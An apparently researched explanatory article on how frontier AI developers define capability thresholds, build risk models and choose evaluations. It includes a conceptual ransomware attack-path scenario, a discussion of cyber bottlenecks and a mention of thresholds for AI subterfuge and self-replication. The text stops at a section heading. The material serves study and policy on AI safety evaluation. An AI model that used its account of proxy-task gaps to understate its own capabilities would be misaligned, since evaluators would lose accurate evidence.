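# Defining Capability Thresholds as Evaluation Results, and Revising Them as Evaluations and Risk Models Inform Each Other

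## What capability thresholds, evaluations and risk models are

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, policies that link each threshold to particular safeguards. Each company has its own name for this document. Developers and outside testers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. They decide which capabilities deserve a threshold by writing risk models, which are step-by-step accounts, with or without numbers, of how an AI capability would lead to a harm. Many sources call these "threat models".

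The hard part is connecting capability thresholds, evaluations and risk models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls for heightened safeguards when an AI system can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Nobody can run that threshold as a test. Evaluators instead measure things like the share of virology questions a model gets right, or the marks that experts give to a plan a volunteer wrote with the model's help. Someone must then decide whether the model helps significantly if volunteers using it earn marks 50% higher than volunteers using a search engine, or twice as high, or if it beats most virologists on written questions but nobody has watched a novice use it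 in a laboratory. A wrong decision means either a dangerous release or months of work on unnecessary safeguards.

The *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports ten kinds of biological test, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, long virology exercises and knowledge quizzes. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help in question, so it released the model under the stronger safeguards.

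### The threshold and the result that counts

Discussions of this subject tend to use "threshold" for quite different things. Here they are for a single danger, with invented numbers:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A limit on what a model can do before safeguards must rise | The model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Risk threshold | A limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself | The yearly chance that the model contributes to an attack killing over 1,000 people stays below 1 in 10,000 |
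| Crossing criterion | The evaluation result, stated beforehand, that will count as reaching the capability threshold | Novices with the model earn at least twice the marks of novices with a search engine, on plans that experts grade blind |

The documents use the word "threshold" loosely. Anthropic labels the relevant column of its policy's table "Capability or usage threshold", but a few pages earlier it writes of evaluations that determine whether "risk thresholds" have been passed. A reader who wants to know what a company has promised should check which row of the table the promise belongs to.

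Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, but few contain criteria for deciding whether a model has crossed them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine have capability thresholds, but only two, xAI's and Magic's, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Critics and defenders of advance commitments interpret this position very differently.

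For some thresholds it is not even clear that a test could do the job. One of OpenAI's definitions of its top level for AI self-improvement is that a model causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The company would learn of that from its own records, after the fact. (OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, and pairs it with a leading one: a superhuman research-scientist agent.)

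### Why capability stands in for risk

People ultimately care about harm, and safety standards define risk as the probability and severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. So why not set the limits on risk directly?

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, gives the usual reasons for basing thresholds on capability rather than on risk or training compute. Aviation regulators set limits on risk, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of data and failure modes that engineers understand. AI developers have no such record, and they face failure modes that may be entirely new. Training compute can be measured by anyone with the training records, but it tracks danger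 poorly, because better algorithms can produce a risky model from less compute and a very large model may have only benign abilities. Capability falls between the two. It is closer to harm than compute is, and a developer can measure it before release.

The price is that a good deal drops out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes this easy to see, because the company prints each capability threshold next to the risk it worries about. For biology and chemistry, the lower of its two thresholds, High, is a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The associated risk is that terror attacks by non-state groups become significantly more likely and more frequent. Getting from the capability to the risk takes facts about the world. A crude way to write it is

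$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance that an attempt succeeds} \times \text{damage per success}$$

A capability evaluation is evidence about only part of the middle factor. A more capable model might also lead more people to try, or increase the damage, but the evaluation doesn't measure either effect.

Thresholds describe the people involved by their skill or resources, such as OpenAI's "novice" or the well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. They don't specify how many such people exist, what those people want, or what defences are in place. If every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders, a model with the same score would pose less danger than it does when some suppliers don't.

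A developer's own safeguards also affect risk. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, and rated it Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reported. Restricting access changes the risk a great deal without changing the capability rating. The risk also depends on how people use the model. OpenAI said its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix, whereas attackers with the same capability would have raised the risk instead of lowering it.

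Developers leave safeguards out of the measurement partly on purpose. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's overview of developers' tests, lists set-ups that use "helpful-only" variants, which are versions of a model without the training to refuse dangerous requests. A user may find a way round the refusals, or a thief may remove them from a stolen copy, so it makes sense to measure what the model can do without them.

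Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) depends partly on how a system is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving a model more access, without changing the model itself.

### From scenario to decision, and back

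Four things link a worry about mass harm to a decision about a model: a harm scenario, the capability it requires, a proxy task for that capability, and a score on that task.

The first step is to identify a scenario. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* (2025) says that Google starts by looking for situations in which the model could plausibly give an attacker enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. *Uplift* is the improvement in people's performance with an AI system over their performance with other available tools. Companies differ on which other tools they use for the comparison. OpenAI compares with what was available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic compares with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A trial that gives the control group a current chatbot therefore uses a different baseline from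 these frameworks, and will probably find less uplift.

The risk modeller works out from the scenario what the AI model would have to be able to do. It helps to look for a *bottleneck*, a step that most actors fail at without AI help. A model that recites information novices can already find in a library adds little, but one that is good at troubleshooting failed experiments matters a lot if novices reliably get stuck there. OpenAI uses this idea in its High threshold for cybersecurity, which describes a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

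Responsible evaluators won't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use a *proxy task*, a safe, testable task that stands in for a step in the risk model. The Future of Life Institute's examples for biology include virology questions that combine text and images, attempts to get past DNA order screening, and part of LAB-Bench, a set of problems on expert biological skills. Each covers at most part of a step. For example, a model can do well on written virology questions and still be little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying.

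The score depends on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A low score after a poor attempt is weak evidence about what the model can do. With a good attempt, evaluators hope to show with adequate confidence either that the model lacks the capability (*ruling it out*) or that the model has it (*ruling it in*). The two conclusions need separate cut-offs, and a model can fall between them, as Opus 4 did. A test reaches *saturation* when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. A very dangerous model and a mildly worrying one may then get similar scores.

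Because models improve between tests, some developers add an *alert threshold*, a result set below the capability threshold that triggers closer assessment or preparation. Google places one slightly below each of its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels, to signal that a model may reach that level soon, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. These alert thresholds give early warning of severe harm, unlike the Tracked Capability Levels that Google added in April 2026, which mark harms that are significant but not severe and carry proportionate safeguards. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes both.

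People then make the final decision. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. A case from 2026 shows how much judgement this involves. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development, citing expert assessments as well as its internal evaluations. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model met the threshold.

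Evaluation results can also change the risk model. Suppose volunteers with access to an AI model write excellent plans but fail at the laboratory bench just as often as volunteers without it. Planning was evidently not the bottleneck, so the risk modeller has to rewrite the scenario, and the next evaluation should test bench work. The capability threshold may have to change as well.

Anthropic's record of changes to its policy includes several such changes. In 2023 the company treated a model's ability to copy and sustain itself without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards, partly to have a threshold while it worked out what the threats were. In October 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not warrant those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. In May 2026 it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons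 to fit the risk model better. Anthropic attributes these changes to a better understanding of the threats and does not name a particular test result, so the record is good evidence that thresholds follow risk models but only weak evidence that evaluations correct those models. OpenAI similarly stopped setting thresholds for autonomous replication in 2025 because it judged the risk model too immature.

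### Where the frameworks came from, and which are current

METR introduced the idea in 2023. A developer commits to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, and to hold the model back if it cannot apply them. People often call this an if-then commitment. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, and the European Union's Code of Practice and a California law included provisions for similar frameworks.

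| Company | Framework | First version | Latest version | Main thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Capability or usage thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2 (15 April 2025) | High, Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |

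Anthropic's version 3.4 was in force in mid-August 2026. Google DeepMind still listed 3.1 as its newest edition on 23 September, according to Rijo. In October, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed Google's next flagship model against both kinds of level. OpenAI's text is the oldest and the most likely to change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company began to rewrite it in August 2026, but news coverage up to the start of December mentions no published successor.

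In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree on common ceilings based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. OpenAI's leaders want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass such a ceiling, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal keeps the if-then form but drops the harm scenario, because perplexity does not correspond to a step in any risk model. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own figures,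 since they come from the company's internal code.

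## Writing the risk model and deriving the tests from it

A risk modeller can get from a worry to a set of tests in six moves:

1. Choose the actor, the target and the harm.
2. Break the path from the actor to the harm into steps.
3. Record how often each step succeeds without AI.
4. Find the bottlenecks.
5. Choose a proxy task for each bottleneck.
6. Write down what each proxy task leaves out.

Evaluators are often tempted to start at move 5, with a test they already have, and several of the failures described below begin that way.

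### A ransomware scenario

One example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a firm's files until the firm pays. The actor is a small criminal group that can use hacking tools it buys but can't write its own. The target is a mid-sized firm with an IT department but nobody watching the network at night. The harm is the ransom plus the business the firm loses while its systems are down.

These choices shape the rest of the model. If the target were a hospital, the harm would include deaths. If the actor were a state intelligence service, there might be no bottlenecks, because it already employs people who can do every step. Some AI harms have no hostile actor, which is why *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers "risk modelling" to "threat modelling". For an accident, the modeller would start from a system failure instead of a hostile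 actor.

The path has three steps:

- **Contact.** Someone at the firm opens a malicious message or gives away a password.
- **Entry.** The group turns that one account into control of enough of the network to copy and lock files the firm can't do without.
- **Extortion.** The firm pays.

Each success rate covers only the attempts that got through the step before. For example, the entry rate is the share of successful contacts that end in control of the network, not the share of all attacks. If each rate were computed over all attacks, multiplying the rates together would count some failures twice.

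There is a case for using only three steps, though that may look crude beside the fourteen categories of tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, or the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) selects only the ATT&CK tactics that matter to a given scenario. Attackers skip tactics anyway, and a shorter list leaves experts with fewer numbers to estimate. The researchers also decided against attack trees (diagrams that branch from the attacker's goal into the ways of reaching it), because a tree for one typical network has the wrong level of detail for a whole class of targets.

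This short risk model groups several skills under "entry", including gaining an administrator's rights, avoiding detection and finding the backups. An AI model could be good at one and very poor at another. Splitting a step like this before choosing tests for it makes sense, even if the overall risk model keeps three steps.

Data on how often each step succeeds without AI are uneven. Firms send their own staff fake phishing messages as training, so there is decent evidence about contact. For entry, incident responders mostly see attacks that at least partly succeeded, so their records overstate the success rate. Victims who pay a ransom have reasons to keep quiet about it. A rough ranking of the steps is enough to find the bottlenecks, and precise rates matter only for estimating the risk in numbers.

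Suppose experts on such groups judge that contact is easy, because the group can send thousands of messages and needs only one reply. Extortion is harder, but the group can copy what others have done. Most attempts fail at entry, where the group gets into a receptionist's laptop but can't reach the servers without setting off an alarm. Entry is then the bottleneck and deserves most of the testing budget. The other two steps probably each deserve a cheaper test, in case the experts are wrong.

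| Step | Proxy task | What the proxy task omits |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The model writes messages to volunteers who have agreed to receive simulated phishing, and evaluators count the replies | Spam filters, colleagues who warn each other, and the lower guard of people who don't know they are in a study |
| Entry | A novice with the model starts from one ordinary account in a simulated company network and tries to reach the backup server | Staff who notice and respond, the mess of a real network, and the weeks a real group could spend |
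| Extortion | The model picks the most damaging documents out of a large store of invented files, then helps a volunteer bargain with a professional negotiator | Police, insurers, real money, and the problem of collecting it without getting caught |

### Working forwards and backwards

A modeller who studies only past attacks will reproduce those attacks in the risk model. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore trace paths in both directions. The modeller uses forward chaining to work from an aspect of the AI system to the harm it could lead to, and backward chaining to work from a harm to what it would have required. They borrow from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how chains of events could damage a reactor's core.

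Working backwards through the ransomware case, a modeller would see that the firm pays because it can't restore its files, and that it can't restore them because the group reached the backups. The group must therefore be able to find and disable backups, which a general hacking test might not cover. Working forwards, the modeller might start from the fact that a language model can read enormous amounts of text cheaply. A gang that steals a million files can't read them all itself, but with a model it can find the embarrassing contract or the customers' medical records, then demand more money or go after the customers one by one. A modeller probably wouldn't find this branch by studying past cases, because earlier groups had no practical way to read that many files.

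Wisakanto and colleagues describe a full path with six elements: a source in the AI system, the hazard it creates, the intermediate steps, the mechanisms by which the risk spreads or grows, the vulnerability through which harm occurs, and the part of society that is harmed. The three-step scenario omits spread. If one IT supplier serves two hundred firms, a single entry could produce two hundred victims, and a modeller looking at one firm at a time would miss this.

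Besides a capability, the source can be specialist knowledge or an *affordance*, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let a system act. A model that can run commands for days is more useful to a ransomware group than the same model in a chat window. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on what models tend to do, and treat affordances and the deployment setting less systematically.

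Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "bottleneck analysis" for a way of discovering scenarios. The analyst imagines one feature of the AI system at its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed, and asks which harms become possible. This is easy to confuse with finding the step at which attackers get stuck, which comes later, once a scenario exists.

Their method favours breadth over depth, which they defend as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". That seems right for avoiding missed paths, but it helps less with deciding which step of a known path to test.

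### Finding bottlenecks by what they cost the attacker

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) base that decision on attackers' financial costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, they argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it makes expensive stages cheap. If so, evaluators should test the stages that cost attackers the most.

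They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They then used records of past breaches to make a first list of bottlenecks. For malware, which includes ransomware, the list included writing the software, evading detection, delivering the malware, keeping it on the machine and communicating with it secretly.

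Then they checked the idea of bottlenecks against expert estimates. Ten security experts at Google each took two attacks from a set of thirteen severe ones, including the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending each of the seven Kill Chain phases would take if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck.

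Weaponisation, or preparing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and accounted for about 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target, was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for about 19%. Installing the software on the victim's machine accounted for about 3%.

This is better than asking experts which step feels hardest, but the numbers should be treated with caution. With seven phases, an even split would give each about 14%, so the 10% rule would make every phase of an evenly balanced attack a bottleneck. The sample is also small, at thirteen cases. Leaving out just one, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, lowers the average cost of the final phase, in which attackers carry out what they came for, from $525,000 to $16,500.

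The bigger issue is that cost shares don't measure how often novices fail at each step. The experts estimated costs for a skilled professional. Installation might take 3% of a professional's budget, yet nearly every novice might fail at it. If an AI model made weaponisation free, the average attack in the survey would still cost nearly two-thirds as much as before. But a novice who gets past the one step that always stopped them goes from no chance of success to some chance. Cost shares therefore suit thresholds about capable attackers who could do more with the same money. For thresholds about novices, such as the ransomware group above, failure rates are the better guide, though they are harder to obtain.

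To test the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. They recommend measuring how far a model reduces the attacker's cost, for example by comparing its time on a task with a human's. But the scores they report for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old, are shares of challenges solved, so someone still has to judge how many dollars a solved challenge saves an attacker.

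### Several combinations, any of which is enough

The ransomware scenario has had one path so far, but the group could skip the phishing message and exploit a flaw in the firm's remote-login system, or buy a stolen password from another criminal. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), Irregular (the security company that supplied DeepMind's challenges under its earlier name, Pattern Labs) points out that attackers can usually carry out a scenario through several combinations of capabilities, each with its own minimum requirements. According to the paper, a model poses the risk if it meets the requirements for any one combination.

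Write $c_i$ for the model's level on capability $i$, which Irregular reads off success rates at different difficulties, and $r_{ij}$ for the level that path $j$ requires. The model makes the scenario possible when

$$\text{for at least one path } j,\quad c_i \ge r_{ij} \text{ for every capability } i$$

The ransomware group has at least three paths:

- Phishing needs persuasive writing and movement through the network.
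- The remote-login flaw needs skill at exploiting software and movement through the network.
- The bought password needs only movement through the network.

The best way to rule a capability out is to test for something that every known path requires. Showing that the model writes weak phishing messages rules out only one of the three paths, while showing that it can't help anyone move through a network rules out all three. To rule the capability in, a developer needs to show that the model can complete one whole path, not just scattered pieces of different paths. Irregular's own example is of AI agents that attack large corporate networks without human help. A model that can only write targeted phishing messages is irrelevant to that scenario, but the risk changes dramatically once it can also exploit flaws and move between machines at a basic level.

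The requirements should include only what the AI must contribute. A criminal who already knows networks may need the model only for the messages. One model might also supply what another lacks. An evaluator who tests each model alone would then clear both, even though the two together can complete a path.

### The safety case template

The result is an argument that the model failed these tests, so it can't do those steps, so it doesn't enable that harm. A *safety case* sets out such an argument in full, with its evidence, to show that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and railway engineers have long written safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for the risk of cyberattacks. It covers arguments from inability, which hold that a model could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards.

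The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides it like this:

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists the ways a known kind of attack could do harm, each with an actor, a method and a target. The worked example is a technically minded non-expert who looks for security flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The claim becomes that the model can't raise this person to the level of the next tier up, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
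2. **Proxy tasks.** Two sets of capture-the-flag challenges stand in for the real activity, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each has a score that corresponds to an apprentice's ability.
3. **Evaluation settings.** Evaluators decide how to measure performance: the model alone, the model with a human overseer, or people working with the model.
4. **Results.** In each setting the score stays below the apprentice's, and the evaluators show that they made a proper effort to bring out the model's best.

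Nobody can list entirely new kinds of attack in advance, so the developer has to address them separately, by showing that it will monitor for them after release, will revise the safety case if they appear, and can take the model offline quickly.

The template is useful because each division comes with a side-claim that the developer has to write down. Replacing "can't find flaws in a power company's systems" with "fails these challenges" works only if the challenges predict how the model would do against the real systems, and replacing "no unacceptable cyber risk" with a list of risk models requires that the list cover what matters. Goemans and colleagues attach *defeaters* to these side-claims, meaning reasons why the evidence might not support them. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer's list of risk models may be incomplete. Commercial pressure gives evaluators a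 motive to pick tasks the model does badly on. Scoring skills separately may understate what a model can do when it combines them. The proposed remedies are outside review of the task selection and help from national security authorities.

Some side-claims have no supporting evidence, even in the template. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that if the tasks and scores are adequate, the proxy is adequate overall.

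Their most debatable choice is to test the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that a model which can't enable the basic scenarios is unlikely to be a concern in others. This saves a great deal of work, but it assumes that difficulty can be ranked on a single scale. Irregular's rule suggests otherwise, since different paths need different skills, and AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy yet succeed at ones people find hard. A model that can't help an amateur run a scam could still be of considerable help to a specialist searching for flaws.

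The template also measures whether a person rises to a higher tier of skill, so it would miss a ransomware group that stays equally skilled but attacks ten times as many firms, even though the harm might rise nearly tenfold. Goemans and colleagues list scale and frequency among the questions for further work.

### What each kind of test costs and what it can show

No developer has the resources to run the most realistic test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the industry's guide to choosing tests, describes three kinds of assessment.

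| Assessment | In the ransomware scenario | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability | Compare the model's scores on standard cyber tests with those of a model already judged safe | Days, mostly automated | That the model is no more worrying than the earlier one; little if it scores higher |
| Bottleneck | Test whether the model helps a novice move through a simulated network | A few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early findings need a closer look | That a necessary step still blocks the attacker, if the experts picked the right step |
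| Threat simulation | Have novices attempt the whole attack on a mock firm, with and without the model | Extremely resource-intensive and not feasible for every model | How much the model raises success over much of the path, without assuming which steps are bottlenecks |

The natural order is to start with the assessment that takes the least effort and move down the table only when it can't settle the matter. A model well below the frontier may need only the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum adds that developers often run the assessments in parallel or out of order. An occasional simulation is worth running even when no model requires one, because it can expose a wrongly chosen bottleneck. It can also show which scores on the lower-effort tests go with success in the simulation, making those tests more informative for later models.

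Threat simulation is the strongest evidence of the three, but it can overstate or understate the risk. Organisers give volunteers a clear goal and the equipment they need, which removes obstacles that real attackers face. But a trial with few participants may miss a real effect, so a negative result can reflect the study's design rather than the model's limits.

### How the derivation goes wrong

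The most serious failure is a missing path, because careful testing of the other paths can't make up for it. In the ransomware scenario, movement through the firm's network seemed the best thing to test because every known path depended on it. But a group that opens the firm's cloud storage with one stolen password never has to move through the network. A developer could correctly rule out help with entering the network and still release a model that helps the group extort the firm. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, regard gaps like this as close to inevitable. They argue that evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and that AI systems trained on very different material from human experts may find routes that no expert would. Tracing paths in both directions and asking outsiders to look for flaws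 in the risk model before anyone builds a test from it both narrow the gap, but neither can show that the list of paths is complete.

A proxy task can also be easier or harder than the real step. Capture-the-flag challenges are easier in that the solver knows there is a flaw to find, while a real attacker may be searching a system that has none. They can also be harder. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed the model 30 commands per challenge, but a criminal has no such limit and can help the model when it gets stuck. Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a success as proof that the model can do at least that much, but a failure as weak evidence that it can't do the real step.

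The error that matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. A developer who wants to rule a capability out should prefer a proxy that is easier than the real step, since a model that fails the easy version would probably fail the hard one. To rule the capability in, the developer should use a proxy at least as hard as the real step. Most proxies are easier in some respects and harder in others, so an evaluator needs a list of the differences to tell whether the score is too high or too low. This is the practical reason for the sixth move. "No defenders respond" makes the proxy easier, while "one day instead of several weeks" makes it harder, and an evaluator who has written both down at least knows what to investigate.

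The last failure is choosing a test because it already exists. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tries out a method for turning test scores into probabilities. It uses cyberattacks partly because that field had established benchmarks. Within a six-step attack scenario, it studies malware creation because that step resembles ordinary coding, which has several benchmarks. This choice was sensible for trying out a method, but it would be a mistake for setting a threshold. The ransomware group in the scenario buys its tools, so a model that writes excellent malware may do little to help it, and a high score on a coding benchmark would trigger the threshold over a step that was not an obstacle to the group.

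The same habit may explain why, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, tests of cyber capability concentrate on exploiting flaws and tend to overlook evading detection and keeping access to a machine once inside, where models showed real promise. For the ransomware group, entry consists mostly of those neglected skills. One check is to give the written risk model to someone who has never seen the benchmark and ask what they would test. If they suggest nothing like the benchmark, it was probably chosen before the risk model was written.

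## Choosing the result that counts as crossing a threshold

Once a developer has a risk model and some proxy tasks, it still has to say which result would count. The European Union's Code of Practice asks for risk tiers that are "measurable", including at least one that the model has not yet reached, as METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It leaves the choice of measurement to the developer. Take the ransomware group again, whose bottleneck was getting from one employee's account to the firm's backup server. A developer could write at least five quite different crossing criteria for that step (the numbers are invented):

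| Form of criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Pass rate on fixed tasks | The model solves 60% of a set of network-intrusion exercises |
| Parity with human experts | The model solves as many of the exercises as professional security testers do |
| Difficulty reached at a set success rate | The model succeeds at least 10% of the time on exercises of difficulty level 3 |
| Uplift ratio | Novices with the model reach the backup server twice as often as novices without it |
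| Measured effect on the world | Successful break-ins by small groups double in a year, and investigators trace much of the rise to AI |

The same model could meet some of these criteria and miss others. It might match the professionals on the exercises, yet leave novices unable to carry out its instructions. The criteria also differ greatly in how soon they give a result. Exercises can run overnight, a trial with novices takes weeks, and break-in statistics are available only after the damage has occurred.

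### A pass rate on fixed tasks

A pass rate is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Computers can score most such tests, so a developer can rerun them throughout training, and it is clear whether a model has reached a given score. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an example policy for companies whose models trail the leading ones, relies on pass rates for most of its first stage. It lists general benchmarks, such as the MMLU exam and the HumanEval programming problems, and a few that relate more closely to a particular danger, such as the LiveCodeBench programming test for automated AI research. The company sets a threshold score for each. If a model stays below every threshold and has had no special training on chemical or biological data, the company treats it as safe with respect to catastrophic risk. If the model reaches any threshold, the company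 begins more intensive evaluations.

METR left the scores blank but suggests setting those for particular dangers well below what human experts and leading models achieve. For LiveCodeBench, the reference score is 48.8%, from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That number is based on a comparison with existing models, not on a risk model. A model clearly weaker than ones already in wide use probably adds little danger, which is a good reason to skip expensive tests on it. But you can infer almost nothing about the danger of a model that scores 49%, because nobody has worked out what share of LiveCodeBench problems an automated AI researcher would solve.

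METR therefore proposes that companies nearer the frontier publish two numbers for each threshold. The first is a score below which the company is confident that the model lacks the capability, and the second is its best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. A company that publishes only one number should say which it is, because reaching the first score usually isn't enough to show that a model has the capability.

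Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because models approach full marks (OpenAI's o1 scored 91.8% on MMLU) and published questions end up in training data. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, but in October 2024 Anthropic began asking instead for an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger well before a model had the capability of real concern, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

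The change had a drawback, which showed when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the conclusion that the model had not crossed the thresholds in question, since it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which had not crossed them either. But he complained that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes". Comparing each new model with the last one works only as long as the two are actually close in capability.

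Magic and xAI, the two companies that rely most on numeric benchmarks, also kept some discretion over how they use them. xAI's framework sets out quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize". Magic calls its capability levels illustrative and commits to developing detailed evaluations before it deploys frontier coding models. A benchmark score in a framework can therefore be a trigger for action, a trigger for more testing, or just an example, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

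### Parity with human experts

A raw score is easier to interpret when compared with experts' scores. METR's draft policy lists reference scores for two tests of laboratory protocols. On BioLP-Bench, the average human expert scores 38.4%, so o1's 33% is close to the expert average, though it would probably look like a failing grade without that comparison. On the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, a human expert scores 79%, so 33% would be poor. A criterion of "at least 50%" on both tests would therefore be well above the average expert's score on BioLP-Bench but far below the expert's score on ProtocolQA.

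The choice of expert matters as much as the choice of test. An average doesn't show how much experts differ, and the bottleneck in a risk model may be the one specialist a group can't recruit. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns people who might number only in the hundreds worldwide. Matching the average biologist would be weak evidence that a model could replace one of them.

Models and experts also have to be tested under comparable conditions, and often they aren't. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1% on ProtocolQA when evaluators took the consensus of 32 answers, while o1's 33% on BioLP-Bench came from single attempts. Pooling 32 answers is a fair way to estimate what a patient user could get out of a model, but not to compare it with an expert who answers each question once. Evaluators can also put the model at a disadvantage, for example by letting experts use reference books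 while the model has no access to search.

Even a fair comparison on a test doesn't show that a model can match people at a job. A model could beat every engineer at a company on coding problems and still be very bad at deciding which experiment to run next. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research avoids this problem by using the job itself as the standard. One way to cross it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The cost condition is sensible because a model that matches a researcher at a hundred times the salary won't replace many researchers. It also means a model could cross the threshold just by getting cheaper to run.

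A criterion that requires full replacement of human researchers could stay unmet through most of the acceleration that makes automated research dangerous. Suppose an AI system did 90% of a research team's work almost instantly, while people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed. If the work has to happen in sequence, the team would move about ten times as fast, but the system would not have replaced it. Presumably for this reason, Anthropic has a second way to cross the threshold, based on the speed of progress.

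### The difficulty reached at a set success rate

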